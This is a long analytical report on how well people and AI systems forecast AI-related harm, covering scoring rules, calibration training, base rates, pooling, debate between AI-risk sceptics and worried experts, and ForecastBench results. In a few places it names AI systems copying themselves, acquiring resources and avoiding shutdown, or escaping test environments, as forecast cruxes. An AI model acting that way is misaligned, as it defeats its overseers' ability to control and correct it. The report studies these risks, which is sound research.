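Other results are less encouraging. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation supervised by Tetlock, found that accountability generally didn't improve performance on tasks that were politically charged or depended heavily on chance, and sometimes made it worse. Forecasting AI harm has both features. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that accountability "virtually always" influences decisions but can lead people to conform to their audience's views. An AI researcher who answers to colleagues may therefore give a forecast those colleagues find respectable,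 unless an outcome will eventually show who was right.

### How many forecasts it takes to judge a rare risk

For rare events, even prompt and honest scoring gives an answer slowly. Suppose one forecaster gives every event a 1% chance, another gives every event 3%, and 1% is correct. If an event doesn't happen, the 1% forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.03² − 0.01² = 0.0008. If it does, the 3% forecaster's is better by 0.99² − 0.97² = 0.0392. The 1% forecaster's average lead per question is therefore

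0.99 × 0.0008 − 0.01 × 0.0392 = 0.0004.

The variance formula in Serafini and colleagues gives this lead a standard deviation of √(0.01 × 0.99) × 0.04 ≈ 0.00398, about ten times the lead itself. For the expected lead to reach 1.96 standard errors, a common threshold for statistical significance, the two forecasters would have to answer

(1.96 × 0.00398 ÷ 0.0004)² ≈ 380 questions.

If 3% were correct, it would take about 1,100 questions to separate the 1% forecaster from the 3% forecaster by Brier score. With the logarithmic score, it would take about 560 questions if 1% were correct and 810 if 3% were. These figures are rough, and even with that many questions the actual lead would miss the threshold about half the time. After only 100 questions, the 1% forecaster would have the better Brier score 19% of the time even if 3% were correct.

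The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. There aren't hundreds of independent AI catastrophes to ask about, and at one question a year, collecting 380 outcomes would take 380 years.

Paying forecasters for accuracy doesn't work for the worst outcomes either. Lehmann compares it to asking employees how likely their firm is to go bankrupt, when the firm itself will pay the reward for accuracy later. The employees can collect only if the firm survives, so their best strategy is to say the risk is zero. A forecaster has the same incentive if she expects that a catastrophe would leave nobody able to pay her or make the money useless to her.

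*Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) finds that concern for reputation is enough to distort forecasts of when an event will happen, even without payment. Removing all rewards would in principle remove the distortion, but in practice forecasters would still care about their reputations, and there would be no check on accuracy. The paper also considers estimating the distortion and correcting for it afterwards.

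### Using short-run questions instead

One remedy is to score people on questions that resolve soon and give more weight to the long-run views of those who do well. This works only if people who are more accurate on short-run questions also tend to be more accurate on long-run ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found that short-run accuracy in the XPT didn't predict views on long-run risk.

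Choice-matching tries to reward honesty by using the connection between people's short-run and long-run views. Lehmann illustrates it with a question about how much of the world's energy will come from fusion in 2100. Each person is grouped with people who gave similar answers. Everyone also forecasts whether a company will reach a fusion milestone by 2030, and each person's reward depends partly on the accuracy of her group's 2030 forecasts. A fusion sceptic should want to be grouped with other sceptics, because she expects their 2030 forecasts to be the most accurate.

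The method fails if people don't see the two questions as connected. Researchers in Warsaw paired a question about how much people would pay for solar panels with one about how much they would give to reforestation. Only 54% of people in a related survey thought the answers would rise together, and 25% thought one would fall as the other rose.

A short-run question about AI also has to divide people with different long-run views. Suppose people who fear a catastrophe put the chance of a milestone at 60%, and others put it at 40%. If AI reaches the milestone, the evidence favours the worried group by only 1.5 to 1. Even that is weak evidence about catastrophe unless the group expects the milestone and the catastrophe for the same reasons. A question about how often AI agents break out of controlled tests might be more informative than one about mathematics scores, but nobody has shown that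 it would be.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

*Reciprocal scoring* avoids the wait by scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' answers. Organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records, divide them into separate teams, and reward each person for being close to the other team's median. If forecasters expect the other team to try to answer accurately, their best way to match its median is to do the same.

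That reasoning can fail, as Karger and colleagues show with an example. Three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all do serious research and say 500 million, but they would win the same prize if they all said zero without doing any. Saying zero no longer wins the prize if everyone knows that at least one person will always do the research, and everyone expects others who do it to reach the same conclusion.

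One experiment with online participants included a group of 428 people who were told they would be scored on how close their forecasts came to those of a panel of superforecasters. Their median accuracy was almost identical to that of people scored on the real outcomes, and clearly better than that of people who were not scored. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts, they did slightly worse than people scored on outcomes but still better than the unscored group.

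Lehmann objects that these participants were predicting people they probably thought were better forecasters than themselves. Two equally skilled teams predicting each other might behave differently. Skilled forecasters might also be better at colluding, and experts might leave out information they don't expect the other team to have.

Karger and colleagues answer the last objection by proposing large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But the person who finds it must still persuade enough teammates to move the median. The independence assumption also fails for information held inside one AI company.

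In August 2020, Karger and colleagues tried the method on a real problem. Two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated US COVID-19 deaths under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly without communicating, with a correlation of 0.83. Most of their estimates can't be checked, because the policies didn't take effect as described. The forecasts that assumed no new policy can be checked, and they were much too low despite the teams' close agreement. The combined median was 280,000 deaths for 2020, when almost 379,000 people died, and about 110,000 for 2021, when almost 317,000 died in the first nine months.

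In a follow-up survey, seven of the 19 respondents said they had sometimes deliberately reported something other than their exact belief, by about 15% on average.

Forecasts about AI are most at risk from errors that forecasters share. If the XPT had scored superforecasters and experts on the Olympiad question by how closely they matched each other's forecasts, someone who privately saw a 40% chance of AI winning gold would have scored best by giving a single-digit probability, even though 40% turned out to be nearer the truth.

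Evidence on similar methods is mixed. Lehmann cites a 2025 study in which scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts improved their accuracy on low-probability events as much as scoring them with the Brier score did. But in a simpler game that rewarded matching reports, participants soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, and people on a flat fee were more honest. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can verify and concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend them in practice.

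### Letting a panel or an audit decide

Another remedy is a panel vote, which LEAP uses for its questions about AGI and the pace of AI progress. Unlike in reciprocal scoring, panelists who vote later can use evidence that the original forecasters didn't have.

But the voters may also be the forecasters, who could improve their scores by voting for the answer they had predicted. With several hundred voters, one person changes the result by less than a percentage point, so this should matter little unless many voters would gain from the same answer. Organisers could avoid the problem by giving the vote to people who hadn't made forecasts.

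Some outcomes are knowable but expensive to establish, such as whether AI contributed materially to a particular cyberattack. Organisers can investigate a random sample of these. Lehmann points out that a proper score remains proper even if the forecast only might be checked. Forecasters could give probabilities for 1,000 attacks, and investigators could examine 50 chosen at random. Since forecasters wouldn't know which 50, they would get their best expected score by being honest about all of them. The sample must not depend on the outcomes, because investigating only the most damaging attacks would bring back the incentive to overstate the risk.

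## Does training in calibration and base rates help?

In randomised trials, an hour or less of training in probability made volunteers better at forecasting world events, and the benefit lasted for months. One of the lessons was to start from a *base rate*, which is how often something has happened in a set of comparable past cases (the *reference class*). That advice is hard to follow for harm from AI, because reasonable choices of reference class give very different answers.

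### The Good Judgment Project trials

The main evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that competed in IARPA's forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. The team randomly assigned volunteers to training or no training, then scored their forecasts on 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. Volunteers earned up to $250 a year for taking part, regardless of accuracy.

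Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe the tournament's first two years in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. The training took about 45 minutes and included questions to check that people had understood it. The main version taught them to look for comparable past cases, average estimates from polls, models and experts, extend trends in quantities that change gradually, and watch for overconfidence. A second version, which the team tested only in the first year, taught people to imagine several futures and question their assumptions.

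*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) covers all four years and includes only people who answered more than 30 questions in a year. Scores are on the doubled Brier scale, where lower is better.

| Tournament year | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2011–12 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

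These gains are modest. For someone who gave the same probability to the right answer on every yes-or-no question, improving their score from 0.42 to 0.38 would mean raising that probability from about 54% to 56%. But forecasters' scores don't differ much. Assuming the scores followed a bell curve, the average trained person did better than about 73% of untrained people in the second year and about 61% in the fourth.

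Trained forecasters did better than untrained ones at both the start and the end of each tournament, which lasted about nine months. The benefit lasted most of a year, though the trained forecasters could reread the material whenever they liked. The team revised the module every year, so the trials don't show whether a single session would still help several years later.

The four years were not independent experiments, because people who returned stayed in the same group. Mellers and colleagues report that 86% of second-year participants were returning. Excluding people who answered few questions could also have distorted the comparison, since trained forecasters attempted fewer questions in the first year. The exclusion probably doesn't explain the benefit of training, because Mellers and colleagues also found a benefit when they analyzed nearly the whole first-year sample of about 1,600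 people.

A bigger doubt is whether the module's content produced the benefit. The untrained group got nothing in place of the module, so some of the improvement may have come from feeling prepared or taking the task more seriously. The second version of the module taught rather different things, yet it worked just as well in Chang and colleagues' first-year sample (an 11% improvement). On the other hand, trained forecasters didn't put in more time. In the fourth year they spent 3.7 hours a week on the tournament and untrained forecasters spent 4.1, a difference that could easily be chance. Trained forecasters did update their forecasts more often in the first year, but this explained only about a sixth of their advantage.

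Training improved both calibration and discrimination. All the groups were overconfident, and the untrained group was the most overconfident. Across the tournament, forecasts of 100% made soon after a question opened were right only about 70% of the time, often because people then failed to update them.

### Which lessons went with accuracy

By the fourth year the module taught ten principles. When trained forecasters explained a forecast, they could tick the principles they had used, and Chang and colleagues compared the forecasts' scores. The table shows seven of the ten principles.

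| Principle ticked | Explanations | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare with similar past cases | 580 | 0.17 |
| Use mathematical or statistical models | 453 | 0.26 |
| Decide which questions deserve effort | 330 | 0.26 |
| Hunt for the right information | 2,992 | 0.38 |
| Consider the rules and habits of institutions | 847 | 0.44 |
| Take in other perspectives | 531 | 0.63 |
| Review past forecasts for mistakes | 88 | 1.04 |
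| None | 2,087 | 0.37 |
| Untrained forecasters | 6,622 | 0.49 |

When Chang and colleagues tested all ten principles together, comparison with past cases was the only one associated with significantly better scores. This is weaker evidence than the trial, because forecasters chose which principles to use. They probably used past cases when a question had a long, countable history, and such questions tend to be easier. These associations can be misleading. For example, reviewing mistakes was associated with very poor scores because people mostly review a forecast after it has gone wrong.

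Base rates also can't explain most of the benefit of training. Forecasters ticked that principle for fewer than one in ten of their explanations, and trained people who ticked no principles still did better than untrained people. Researchers would have to assign the lessons separately to find out what each one contributes.

Older research also gives calibration training some support. Chang and colleagues cite three experiments, published between 1980 and 2000, in which feedback on probability judgements improved calibration and discrimination. They add that simply telling people about a bias is the cheapest method and the least effective. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* calls the study by Chang and colleagues "especially compelling" and reports that the foundation Open Philanthropy was persuaded enough by the evidence to have a calibration game built for its staff.

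The Good Judgment Project trained people to forecast politics and economics, and the app study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues used American football. Neither tested whether training improves forecasts about AI.

### How to forecast from a base rate

In September 2011, for example, the team asked whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year.

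1. *Choose a reference class.* The best forecasters used earlier four-month periods.
2. *Count.* Such a confrontation had happened in about 20% of them.
3. *Adjust for the case at hand.* As the weeks passed quietly, they lowered their estimates. If the risk is constant, a 20% chance over four months leaves about 4% for the last 20 days of December.

On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. On the forecasting question this resolved, trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Those scores correspond to forecasts of roughly 15% and 19%. The result is weak evidence against using base rates, because events with a 20% chance happen one time in five, so a good method will sometimes score worse than a poorer one on a single question.

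### A base rate for something that has never happened

Estimating a base rate by counting past events fails when the count is zero, because the estimate implies that the event is impossible. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that avoids this. It treats each year as a trial with an unknown but constant chance of the event, and initially assumes that every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After n years without the event, the chance that the next year also passes without it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is equivalent to adding two imaginary years to the record, one with the event and one without.

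The chance that the next m years are all quiet is

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

because everything in between cancels. The chance of at least one event is therefore m/(n + m + 1).

Suppose we want the chance that a single AI-driven event kills at least 50 people between 2026 and 2050, so m = 25. We also have to assume that no such event had happened by the end of 2025. Whether that is true depends on the definition, as the case of AI-enhanced drones in Ukraine showed. Finally, we have to choose when to start counting. We could start in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI, in about 2012, when deep learning took off, or in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release.

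| Start of the count | Quiet years (n) | Chance by 2031 | Chance by 2035 | Chance by 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1956 | 70 | 8% | 12% | 26% |
| 2012 | 14 | 29% | 40% | 62.5% |
| 2023 | 3 | 60% | 71% | 86% |
| LEAP experts, for comparison | – | 15.5% | 31% | 62% |

All three rows use the same formula and the same record of zero events, so the gap between 26% and 86% shows how much the result depends on the choice of reference class. That gap is more informative than the close match between the 62.5% in the second row and the experts' figure. The match proves nothing, because a different starting year would have given a different percentage. The experts' event also includes $100 billion in damage without any deaths, and the match disappears at the earlier dates.

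A single past event would greatly change the answer. If one had already happened, the chance of another by 2050 would be 87% measured from 2012 and 46% measured from 1956. Someone who counts the drones as such an event should therefore be more confident of another than someone who doesn't, even if they agree about everything else.

Laplace's rule also makes the estimated danger fall over time. Counting from 2012, the estimated chance is 6.25% in 2026 but only 2.5% in 2050 if nothing has happened by then, because the rule treats each uneventful year as evidence of safety. Few organisations relied on AI in 2013, so the absence of harm that year is little evidence of how safe AI will be in 2040. It would be better evidence if AI stayed the same.

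One adjustment is to count the amount of AI in use instead of years. If AI systems do ten times as much work from 2026 to 2050 as they did from 2012 to 2025, the quiet record counts as 14 units and the future as 140, so the chance rises to 140/155, or 90%. This assumes that each unit of work stays as dangerous as before, and better defences would lower the figure. By this stage, the estimate depends mostly on the forecaster's own judgement about AI.

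### An attempt to choose the class carefully

The most thorough attempt to solve this problem is about when AGI will arrive, rather than when AI could cause harm. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asks what someone should believe about that date if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI research since 1956 and that it had not yet produced AGI. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

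Applied to the years 1956 to 2019, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejects that figure because the rule absurdly implies that the researchers at Dartmouth had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The 91% figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. It assumes one-year trials, and becomes 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

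His solution is to choose the first-year chance from evidence about other projects. If that chance is 1 in N, his simplest version gives

chance of success in the next m years = m/(N + n + m − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2. To choose N for AGI, Davidson used four reference classes.

| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | How informative he finds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
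| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | Above 1 in 3,000, with estimates of 1 in 300 and 1 in 50 | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100, or below 1 in 300 | Weakly |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least |

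For the first class, he lists 11 successes, from fields such as physics and medicine, that took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out failures, and he allows for this in his lower estimate. The data are best for the conjectures, but he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He settles on about 1 in 300, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

The estimate changes again when he redefines a trial. The central estimate is 8% if each trial is a fixed percentage increase in the research done so far, and 15% if it is a fixed increase in the computing power used to develop an AI system. The second figure is higher because he expected computing power to grow quickly, which would produce many trials in a few years. His overall estimate, which combines these versions and includes some chance that AGI is impossible, is 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by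 2100.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the method and stresses how heavily it depends on a subjective choice of reference classes. A reader of the explainer on the forum LessWrong called the method "useless", arguing that AI research has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability that bears on all the later ones.

Davidson concedes that research isn't a series of identical trials, but argues that his results come from the inputs rather than this assumption. He compared his method with models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. Those models gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades the two approaches agreed to within a factor of two. He admits that this comparison isn't conclusive because he tried only a few such models.

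The method's more serious weakness is that it ignores how capable AI systems are, which most people would consider the best evidence. Davidson wrote in 2021 that this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were then nowhere near AGI. After five years of rapid progress, it probably makes them too low. His yearly version, updated to the end of 2025, gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2039, whereas LEAP's experts give about 20%. Definitions differ, but much of that gap presumably comes from what the experts have seen AI do.

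His formula can also give the chance of a deadly AI event. The table shows that chance between 2026 and 2050 for three starting beliefs.

| Chance in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 26% | 62.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 24% | 52% |
| 1 in 100 | 13% | 18% |

The start year affects a forecast less if the forecaster already thought the event unlikely, because years without one are then no surprise. But the forecast then depends heavily on that starting belief, and Davidson's classes are little help in choosing it because they describe projects that people were trying to complete. A better class might be earlier technologies, such as railways, aircraft and industrial chemicals. Forecasters could count how many years each was in wide use before it first killed 50 people in one event. They would still disagree about which technologies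 to include and when wide use began, but they would have past events to count.

### Did base rates mislead forecasters about AI?

Superforecasters are known for starting from base rates, yet in the XPT they gave low chances to the AI results that occurred. Base rates could have contributed, because AI had never won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, and most things that have never happened don't happen in the next three years. A forecaster who applies that rule to AI will be surprised whenever the technology improves quickly.

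People often argue that a trend's growth rate is itself a base rate. If a quantity has doubled every seven months for years, the natural forecast is that it will double again in the next seven, and predicting no change would ignore the record. The Good Judgment Project taught this too, including "historical trends" among the five principles in its first module. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters in the XPT had difficulty beating forecasts that extended the trend, though this finding covered all subjects, not just AI.

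The reply is right about steady trends, such as METR's time horizons, where LEAP's experts expected much slower growth than the record suggested. It is wrong about the MATH benchmark, where extending the flat record would have missed the sudden jump. Trends also end, and forecasters have to decide how much of the past to include. METR's horizon, for example, has doubled faster recently than before.

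Forecasters could also use base rates to estimate whether a trend will continue. They could list AI measures that grew at a steady rate for two years and count how many kept up that rate for a third. They could also list benchmarks with flat scores and count how often the scores jumped within a year. Each count would give a probability that the pattern continues, which is more useful than assuming that it always or never does.

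Base rates sometimes suggest more harm than experts expect and sometimes less. If cybercrime losses keep growing at their recent rate, they will exceed even the experts' rapid-progress forecast for 2031. In the laboratory trial, the useful base rate was how often beginners complete such work at all, which forecasters tended to overestimate.

### Where training is likely to help

Training should help most with questions like those in the trials, which have a clear answer within about a year and some history that can be counted. Examples are whether reported cybercrime losses will pass a certain figure, or whether another AI company will disclose that its agents broke into an outside system. Training should also reduce overconfidence. The AI Digest's respondents showed overconfidence by giving narrow ranges for company revenue, but training in probability would not have corrected the outdated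 figure they started from.

There is much less reason to expect training to improve forecasts of a catastrophe in 2050. In the first two years of the trials, questions stayed open for 102 days on average and never for more than 418. Mellers and colleagues found the same benefits with the logarithmic score, which suits rare harms better. But they had only 199 outcomes, far too few to tell whether training helps people distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 1%. The trials also can't show whether forecasters will choose a good reference class after an hour of training when none is obvious.

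The volunteers were well educated, but the team didn't choose them for their knowledge of the subject. AI specialists might gain more from the training if they know the technology but lack practice with probabilities, or less if they trust their own detailed picture over base rates. LEAP could test this by training a random half of its experts. With 339 people, it would have a good chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the third year of the Good Judgment Project.

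The result would need careful interpretation because outcomes in AI are correlated. If the module made people expect less change, the trained group would score badly if AI sped up and well if it stalled. To distinguish better judgement from a bias that happened to match events, LEAP would have to repeat the comparison over several years and include questions on which slower AI progress doesn't favour the same answer.

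## Do pooling, debate and AI forecasters help?

Combining several people's forecasts usually gives a more accurate forecast than the typical individual's, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them share. Months of debate have barely changed anyone's estimate of the risk from AI. AI forecasters now do about as well as very good human forecasters on short-run questions, but few of those questions resemble the ones that matter for AI harm.

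### Why a pooled forecast can beat most of its members

Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening, and five people put it at 5%, 10%, 22%, 40% and 60%. The simplest way to pool their forecasts is to take the median, 22%. Another way is to average their log-odds, which are the logarithms of the odds. An event's odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. Converting the average log-odds back to a probability gives 21.7%.

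On average, a forecast's Brier score is worse than the best possible score by the square of the forecast's distance from the true chance. The table shows this penalty and what it would be if the true chance were 70%.

| Forecast | Penalty if the true chance is 20% | Penalty if the true chance is 70% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.0225 | 0.4225 |
| 10% | 0.0100 | 0.3600 |
| 22% (also the median) | 0.0004 | 0.2304 |
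| 40% | 0.0400 | 0.0900 |
| 60% | 0.1600 | 0.0100 |
| 21.7% (log-odds average) | 0.0003 | 0.2330 |

If the true chance is 20%, some of the five forecasts are too high and others too low, so their errors largely cancel out. The median is no closer than the forecast of the person who said 22%, but nobody knew beforehand that she would be closest, and someone else will probably be closest on the next question. Over many questions, the pooled forecast can therefore be more accurate than most of the individual ones. If the true chance is 70%, all five forecasts are too low, and so is any average of them. The median is then further off than two of the five forecasts, and the log-odds average is further off than three.

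The choice of pooling method matters most for rare harms. If the lowest forecaster had said 0.0001% instead of 5%, the median would still be 22%, but the log-odds average would fall to 3%. A single forecast of zero would make that average zero.

Pooling can also waste evidence. Suppose five people start at 50%, and each finds an independent piece of evidence that justifies raising that to 70%. Together, the five pieces justify odds of (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, which is a probability of 98.6%. But the median and the log-odds average of the five forecasts are both still 70%, which would be right only if all five people had found the same evidence.

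The Forecasting Research Institute scored the first 38 questions in the XPT and found that the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. If accuracy follows a bell curve, that puts the median forecast at about the 84th percentile of participants. There was weak evidence that the pooled forecasts beat assuming nothing would change, but they didn't beat a simple extension of the trend. On the AI questions, most participants underestimated progress, so pooling had little chance of correcting the error.

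### Four months of argument in the XPT

Debate might help where pooling fails, because one person who sees a shared mistake can point it out. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that XPT participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but after four months of discussion neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially moved the other group's views. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For any AI-caused catastrophe, including those that most people would survive, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

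Participants had exchanged millions of words by then, but their views had not converged. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) calls this the tournament's most puzzling scientific question. Some readers thought the superforecasters might never have properly considered the arguments that AI is dangerous, because AI was one subject among many.

### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

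The Forecasting Research Institute tested that explanation in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe recruiting 11 sceptics and 11 people who took the risk of extinction by AI seriously. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put that risk below 1% in the XPT. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two summarised each other's views.

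They forecast whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe", meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before the project | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after the project | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
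| AI beats humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

Debate may not have caused even the worried group's five-point fall. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them. But GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they lowered their estimates because governments and the public were responding to AI risk more than they had expected. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, excluding one who corrected a typing error.

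A lack of understanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement either, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. They also agreed almost exactly about whether very capable AI would exist by 2100. They mainly disagreed about what would follow and how quickly, and their harm dates were centuries apart. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone would be hard even for an advanced AI. The worried group reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

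Pooling these 22 people's forecasts would produce a number that hardly any of them believed. Before the project, the highest forecast among the sceptics was 3% and the lowest among the worried participants was 4%, so the median of the whole group was 3.5%. The mean was about 14.5%. Adding a few more people to either side would change the median a lot.

### What would change their minds

Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates. They and the organisers came up with about 250 candidates, most of which would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would make them more worried. The worried group said they would be less worried if years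 passed without one.

Most other cruxes mattered mainly to one side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics' best cruxes were about new lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. The worried group's best cruxes were about progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Members of both groups also said they would update their views if their peers did. AI's near-term economic effects, and progress in many AI abilities, mattered surprisingly little.

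Even the answer to the METR question would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Such a small change is mathematically unsurprising, because a consistent person's estimate already allows for what she might learn. She can't expect, on average, to become less worried later, so two people can expect the answer to a question to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely each answer is.

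Suppose Rosa thinks there is a 50% chance that evaluators will find the dangerous ability. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% if they do and 10% if they don't, so her overall estimate is 20%. Tom puts those risks at 2% and 0.1%. If he also gives the finding a 50% chance, his overall estimate is about 1%, which is 19 points below Rosa's. After the evaluation, the gap will be either 28 or about 10 points, with equal chances, so it will still average 19. The finding is more useful as a crux if Tom gives it only a 10% chance. His overall estimate is then about 0.3%, so the gap starts at about 20 points. If we take the chance of the finding to be 30%, midway between their views, the gap afterwards will average about 15 points.

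In the XPT, experts and superforecasters had often agreed about short-term AI developments, so those developments could do little to settle their long-term dispute. This may be why better cruxes were hard to find.

A commenter on the Institute's summary wrote that if a long argument fails to persuade people chosen for their forecasting records, that is a strong sign the argument isn't good enough. This has some merit, but the sceptics had earned those records mostly on political questions that resolved within two years, and superforecasters in the XPT turned out to have badly underestimated AI progress. The study was also small, and the organisers chose its participants because they disagreed strongly, so people with less settled views might have changed their views more.

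Measured results seem to change forecasters' estimates more than argument does. Forecasters who learned the result of the laboratory trial sharply lowered the success rate they expected AI users to achieve, and the result gave groups that had disagreed widely a common starting point. But their estimates of the risk of a deadly outbreak changed far less, so even good evidence about one step towards harm may do little to settle a dispute about the harm itself.

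### How ForecastBench compares AI with people

AI forecasters are usually language models that search for news and data, produce several forecasts and combine them. The main comparison with people is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Every two weeks the Institute sets 500 yes-or-no questions about future events, so the answers can't be in a model's training data (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, 2025).

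Half of the questions are "dataset" questions, which a program writes from sources such as share prices, economic statistics and records of conflict. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots than its recent average. The other half are "market" questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, and come from Metaculus and other sites that publish crowd forecasts or betting prices.

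Because entrants answer different questions, the Institute adjusts each Brier score for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's score, so a negative result means the forecaster did better than the market. On dataset questions, it estimates difficulty from many forecasters' results. The two types of question count equally. The Institute then converts the scores to a scale from 0% to 100%, on which a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50%, as Epoch AI explains.

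In October 2025 the superforecasters' adjusted Brier score was 0.081 and the best AI model's was 0.101. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend and projected that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Good Judgment reports that LEAP's forecasters expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score later, with median dates of 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public.

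AI probably matched superforecasters a few months before the projected date. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above them on market questions.

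On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hundreds of entrants in this seasonal contest forecast things like oil prices and whether a US state would restrict data centres. AI systems also came second and fifth, Hindustan Times reported. Jeffrey Liang of Texas built the winning system by himself and said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

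### Objections to the claim of parity

A statistical tie does not prove that an AI system is as accurate as the superforecasters. If Google DeepMind's system were exactly as accurate as they are, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance about one time in seven. For Cassi's system the chance is 41%, so the case for equal accuracy is stronger, but the Institute warns that the ranges of uncertainty are wide.

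The superforecasters also haven't competed since July 2024, when 39 of them answered one set of questions, so the comparison with today's AI depends on the difficulty adjustment. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, adds in *Not So Fast* that they worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts, whereas its own teams discuss and revise theirs. But the human score is the median of a group, so an AI system that matches it has probably beaten most of the individual superforecasters. The Institute plans a new human round for autumn 2026.

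Many of the questions are easy or close to settled. Good Judgment points out that one "market" question was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which depends more on climate data than on political judgement. The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that half of the market questions already had prices within five points of 0% or 100%.

Forecasters on the main leaderboard can also see a recent market price, and some models copy it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received. Dominus tested 527 entrants and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen. None did significantly better after he corrected for the number of tests. On the Institute's scale, someone who copied every price would score about 70.9. The superforecasters, who saw prices too, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6. Copying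 alone therefore can't explain the system's score, but its one-point lead over the superforecasters is far too small to show that it forecasts better.

The Metaculus Cup has different weaknesses. Its human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world, and it rewards entrants for being close to the right answer for as long as possible, which favours a program that can check the news at any hour. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) calls recent tournament placings "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests, even though he works with an AI forecasting company. Metaculus also runs quarterly comparisons between AI systems and its own professional forecasters, and Good Judgment notes that the professionals have won all of them by a large margin. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published on Astral Codex Ten in July, the blogger Scott Alexander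 estimated that the best AI systems would score about 31 on Metaculus's scale and the top professionals 36, and expected parity in about six months.

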